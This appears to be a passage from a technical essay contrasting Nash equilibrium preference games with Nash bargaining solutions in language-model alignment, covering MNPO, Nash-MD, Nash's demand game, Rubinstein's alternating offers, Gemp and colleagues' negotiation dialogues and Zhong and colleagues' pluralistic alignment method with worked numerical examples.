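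In the game of Munos and colleagues, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy doesn't let both players gain by bargaining, because each player receives credit for the other's penalty and the payoffs still add up to 1. In MNPO, each policy's payoff is reduced by its own penalty, with no credit for the other's. With two players the equilibrium is the same, but the total payoff now falls as the policies drift, so both players could gain by agreeing not to drift. In the 60–40 population, with τ at 0.1 and an even reference policy, each policy answers A 73% of the time at equilibrium and gets 0.489, which is 1/2 minus a penalty of 0.011. Each would get 0.5 if both kept to the reference policy, so the Nash bargain is for both to return to it, which undoes the training.

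### Features that mislead

A reader can tell which Nash a method uses by what determines each player's payoff. In a preference game, both players compete for the votes of the same population, while in a bargain between two groups, each group has its own utility function. It is easy to mistake the players in a preference game for two groups of users, and so to describe the equilibrium as a settlement between them.

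The reference policy resembles a disagreement point because both can describe the world before training. Someone who confuses them may claim that training leaves no group worse off than it was under the starting model. Comparing each group's average utility before and after training will show whether that is true. In the 60–40 example with τ at 0.1, people who want B get it 50% of the time from the reference policy but 27% of the time from the trained one. If the reference policy had been the disagreement point, the model would not have changed, because neither camp could have gained without hurting the other. *S2T-RLHF* keeps the two ideas separate, using a reference model to limit drift and a bargaining formula to divide reward among sentences.

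Both kinds of solution can mix several responses, so mixing doesn't show which one a method uses. Mixing also doesn't guarantee a compromise, because each user sees one answer at a time. In the even cycle, every answer is the last choice of a third of the population. One useful test is to count how often each group gets its last choice. Another is to add a response that everyone ranks second and check whether the policy ever gives it. In case 2, the game's solution never did.

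A 50% win rate does not show that a policy serves half the users or shares the benefits equally, because every policy scores 50% against itself, including one that always gives the majority's answer. Splitting the votes by group shows how much support a policy has in each. In the 60–40 population, a policy that always answers A wins 60% of the votes against one that always answers B, with every vote from the majority and none from the minority.

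Nash-MD and Nash welfare both contain a weighted geometric mean, but this doesn't make Nash-MD a bargain between the current model and the reference policy. Nash-MD calculates its mixture from the two policies' probabilities, not from anyone's preferences. Suppose the current policy gives two responses 90% and 10%, the reference policy gives them 50% each, and the two policies have equal weight in the mixture. The square roots of 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.5 are 0.67 and 0.22, which rescale to 75% and 25%. Reversing every vote would leave the mixture at 75–25, although it would change any sensible bargain between the voters. A shared formula also doesn't meet the standard in Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which accepts a correspondence between two models only if a mapping between them preserves the value of each strategy, and hence the solutions.

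Adding players to the game doesn't add stakeholders. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues motivate their method partly by the diversity of annotators, but the players are all policies, and one preference model scores them all. We can see the difference by adding players while keeping the votes the same. In the 60–40 population without a penalty, A has the higher average win rate however many rivals there are, so the training rule leads every policy to answer A. With ten players, each policy then wins a tenth of the time, and 40% of people still get nothing.

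The multiplayer objective that Wu, Huang and colleagues state, unlike their training rule, creates a different incentive because it compares a response with all the others at once. If 40% of people prefer B to A and everyone votes for their favourite response in the group, a policy that answers B against nine that answer A wins 40% of the votes. It would win only 10% by answering A. Minority answers can win more votes because they face less competition, even though no player represents the minority.

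### When a negotiation is itself a game

The two ideas are connected in the theory of negotiation. In 1953, Nash modeled a negotiation as a non-cooperative game, an approach economists call the Nash program. Economists using this approach design a game whose equilibrium gives the parties the same payoffs as a bargaining solution. The players are the parties themselves, each with their own utility.

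Suppose Ann and Ben can share £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann values money in proportion to the amount, while Ben's utility is the square root of what he receives, so he is more averse to risk. If Ann gets £*x*, the Nash product is

$$x\sqrt{100 - x},$$

which is largest when she gets £66.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give her £61.80, so this example can show which rule a negotiation leads to.

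#### Nash's demand game

Ann and Ben each write down how much of the £100 they want, without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total £100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly £100 are an equilibrium, because either player would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. Demands of £100 each are also an equilibrium, in which both get nothing. So this game alone doesn't determine the split.

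Nash's solution was to make the players slightly unsure how much money there is. Let *Q*(*s*) be the probability that there is enough to cover a total demand of *s*. Ann chooses her demand $x_1$ to maximise $x_1 Q(s)$, and Ben chooses $x_2$ to maximise $\sqrt{x_2}\,Q(s)$, where *s* is the sum of the two. Each weighs a slightly larger payoff against a slightly higher risk of getting nothing. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

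$$x_1 = \frac{Q(s)}{-Q'(s)} = 2x_2.$$

Ann therefore demands twice as much as Ben. Suppose the amount of money is between £90 and £100, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at £90. The demands are then about £60.55 and £30.27. If the range is £99 to £100, with a density of the same shape, they are £66.01 and £33.00. As the uncertainty disappears, the demands approach £66.67 and £33.33, the Nash bargaining solution.

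This game still needs an umpire to hold the players to their demands. Binmore objects that players can announce a commitment without being bound by it, and that a theory should explain what binds them.

#### Rubinstein's alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies a negotiation without binding demands. Ann proposes a split, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal after a delay, and they keep taking turns until one accepts. In one version, each round of delay multiplies both players' utilities by δ, a number below 1.

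This game has many Nash equilibria, some of which depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Ben could threaten to refuse anything below £90, but if Ann offered him £80 he would do better to take it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, which leaves only one outcome.

Let *a* be Ann's amount when she proposes and *b* her amount when Ben proposes. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept:

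$$b = \delta a, \qquad \sqrt{100-a} = \delta\sqrt{100-b}.$$

The first equation makes Ann indifferent between taking *b* now and getting *a* one round later, and the second does the same for Ben. Together they give

$$a = 100\,\frac{1+\delta}{1+\delta+\delta^2}.$$

| δ | Ann's amount if she proposes | Ann's amount if Ben proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £85.71 | £42.86 |
| 0.9 | £70.11 | £63.10 |
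| 0.99 | £67.00 | £66.33 |
| Limit as δ approaches 1 | £66.67 | £66.67 |

Serrano points out that the two splits have the same Nash product at every δ. At δ = 0.9, for example, both products are about 383. The splits lie on either side of the maximum and move toward each other as δ rises, so both approach it. If Ben's utility were also proportional to the money he received, the proposer would get £100/(1 + δ), and the limit would be £50 each.

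Patience works like a bargaining weight. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are both proportional to the money they receive, but Ben's shrinks twice as fast with delay, Ann gets two thirds of the money in the limit as the time between offers approaches zero. Maximizing a Nash product with weights of 2/3 for Ann and 1/3 for Ben gives the same split.

#### What counts as disagreement

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two reasons to agree quickly, impatience and the risk that talks break down. They proved that in both cases the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible.

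In the breakdown version, the disagreement point is what each person gets if the talks fail. In the first £100 example, both people value money in proportion to its amount, and the second gets £20 in that case. If each refusal ends the talks with probability *q*, the first person gets £80/(2 − *q*) when proposing. This is £42.11 when *q* is 10%, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it approaches £40, the first person's share under the Nash bargaining solution.

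Now suppose the talks never break down by accident, but the second person can walk away with £20 after refusing an offer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) report in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that an outside option has no effect if its owner would do better to keep bargaining. If both people lose very little by waiting, they therefore split the money about evenly despite the £20. A developer choosing a disagreement point for a group of users should likewise use what would happen to the group without an agreement, which may differ from the best alternative the group could find elsewhere.

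Other rules of negotiation lead to other splits. If each round costs Ann £1 and Ben £2, and both value money in proportion to its amount, Ann gets the whole £100 under Rubinstein's theorem. Hervé Moulin designed a bidding game that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though Binmore finds its rules unnatural. When there are three or more parties and each can veto any proposal, there are again many equilibria. Serrano describes procedures that avoid this, including one in which a party can accept its share and leave while the others keep bargaining.

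#### Why the link doesn't carry over

The Nash program doesn't make the equilibrium of a preference game a bargaining solution, because the demand game and the alternating-offers game both start with parties who can all gain from a deal.

The program also doesn't show that the Nash product is fair. Binmore regards the bargaining solution as a prediction of what self-interested people would agree on, and denies that it has any merit as an ethical rule. He argues that ethical decisions require comparing people's utilities, which Nash's axioms rule out. Serrano is more sympathetic and sees fairness in the symmetry condition. Binmore's objection matters for language models because developers who maximise a Nash product compute the result themselves, without any negotiation, so they can't defend the policy simply as what the users would have agreed to. The guaranteed shares in the previous section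 are a better defence, but they depend on a disagreement point that the developers can justify.

### Two solutions to the same dialogues

In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) computed both kinds of solution for conversations between language models. Two models traded fruit they valued differently in one set of games and tried to agree on a meeting day in another. The strategies were instructions about tone, such as "calm" or "assertive", and another language model estimated the payoffs from the finished dialogue.

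The procedure started with four instructions and found an equilibrium over them. It then generated new instructions, added one that did well against that equilibrium to the set, and repeated the process. The solver searched for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. The players may follow a joint random plan, as long as neither would gain by committing to a fixed strategy before learning the action the plan assigns.

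| Game | Equilibrium after the last round | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trading fruit | Mostly "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" | "Calm" |
| Scheduling a meeting | Mostly "assertive" and "happy" | Roughly the same as the equilibrium |

Gemp and colleagues suggest that both traders in the fruit game may get more in total if they stay calm, which would resemble the prisoner's dilemma. They note that scheduling a meeting is exactly a two-person bargaining problem, so developers might prefer to train models on the bargaining solution for that task.

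The comparison follows one run of the procedure in each game, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is. It also depends on an artificial disagreement point, which Gemp and colleagues set at 0.001 below each player's lowest possible payoff. In the fruit game, refusing to trade is worth zero and a bad trade can be worth less, so the chosen value may be below what the players would get without a deal. In the meeting game, both players get zero if they fail to agree, and no payoff is lower, so the chosen value can be almost the same as the no-deal payoff.

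The models also didn't always use the tone their instructions specified. In a separate check of the fruit game, a classifier recognised the intended tone in 43% of messages, against 33% by chance. For the "submissive" tone, the rate was 17%.

In tests on 200 generated games of each type, a player who switched from no guidance to the equilibrium strategy gained an average of 0.038 in the fruit game and 0.037 in the meeting game. Once both players followed the equilibrium strategy, a player who switched to something else gained only 0.009 and 0.010. These tests measure how well the equilibrium works for one player. A test of the bargaining solution would have to compare both players' payoffs with what they get if they reach no deal.

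### When there are no rewards to multiply

Zhong and colleagues choose between Nash bargaining and Nash equilibrium based on their data. If a reward function explains each party's choices, every policy has an average reward for each party, and Nash welfare is the product of those averages. If a party's preferences form a cycle, there are no rewards to multiply, so Zhong and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner instead.

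1. For each party and each pair of responses, they compute a margin, the share of comparisons that the first response wins minus the share it loses.
2. They average the margins, giving each party equal weight however many comparisons it supplied.
3. They subtract an allowance for limited data from each average margin.
4. For each prompt, they find the lottery whose worst margin against any rival is as high as possible.

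The allowance for a pair of responses is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4MSA^2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *M*, *S* and *A* are the numbers of parties, prompts and responses, δ is now the accepted probability of error, and *n* is the smallest number of times that any party compared the pair.

Suppose that, on one prompt, two parties always choose A and a third always chooses B. The average margin of A over B is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. With 100 comparisons from each party and δ at 0.05, the allowance is 0.37, so the cautious margins are −0.04 for A against B and −0.70 for B against A. The best lottery gives A 95% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons from each party, the allowance falls to 0.12 and the policy always gives A.

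If two parties prefer response A and a third prefers B, and each values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero gives B a third of the probability. In the pairwise method, the two parties can outvote the third, although party labels stop a party with more data from having more influence. The dataset has party labels in both methods, so finding them in a paper doesn't prove that it uses bargaining.

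Zhong and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no other policy can beat the resulting policy by more than a small average margin. Their bound on this margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons but grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is far too loose to cover all the outputs a language model can produce. They also prove a weak form of Pareto efficiency. If each party's own preferences contain no cycles, the policy gives little probability to any response that every party finds no better than some alternative.

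When choices follow Bradley–Terry and there are only one or two parties, the von Neumann winner is also the utilitarian solution. Suppose one party prefers A by a reward gap of 1 and another prefers B by a gap of 2. A wins 73% of the first party's votes and 12% of the second's, an average of about 43%. The von Neumann winner is therefore B, which also has the higher total reward.
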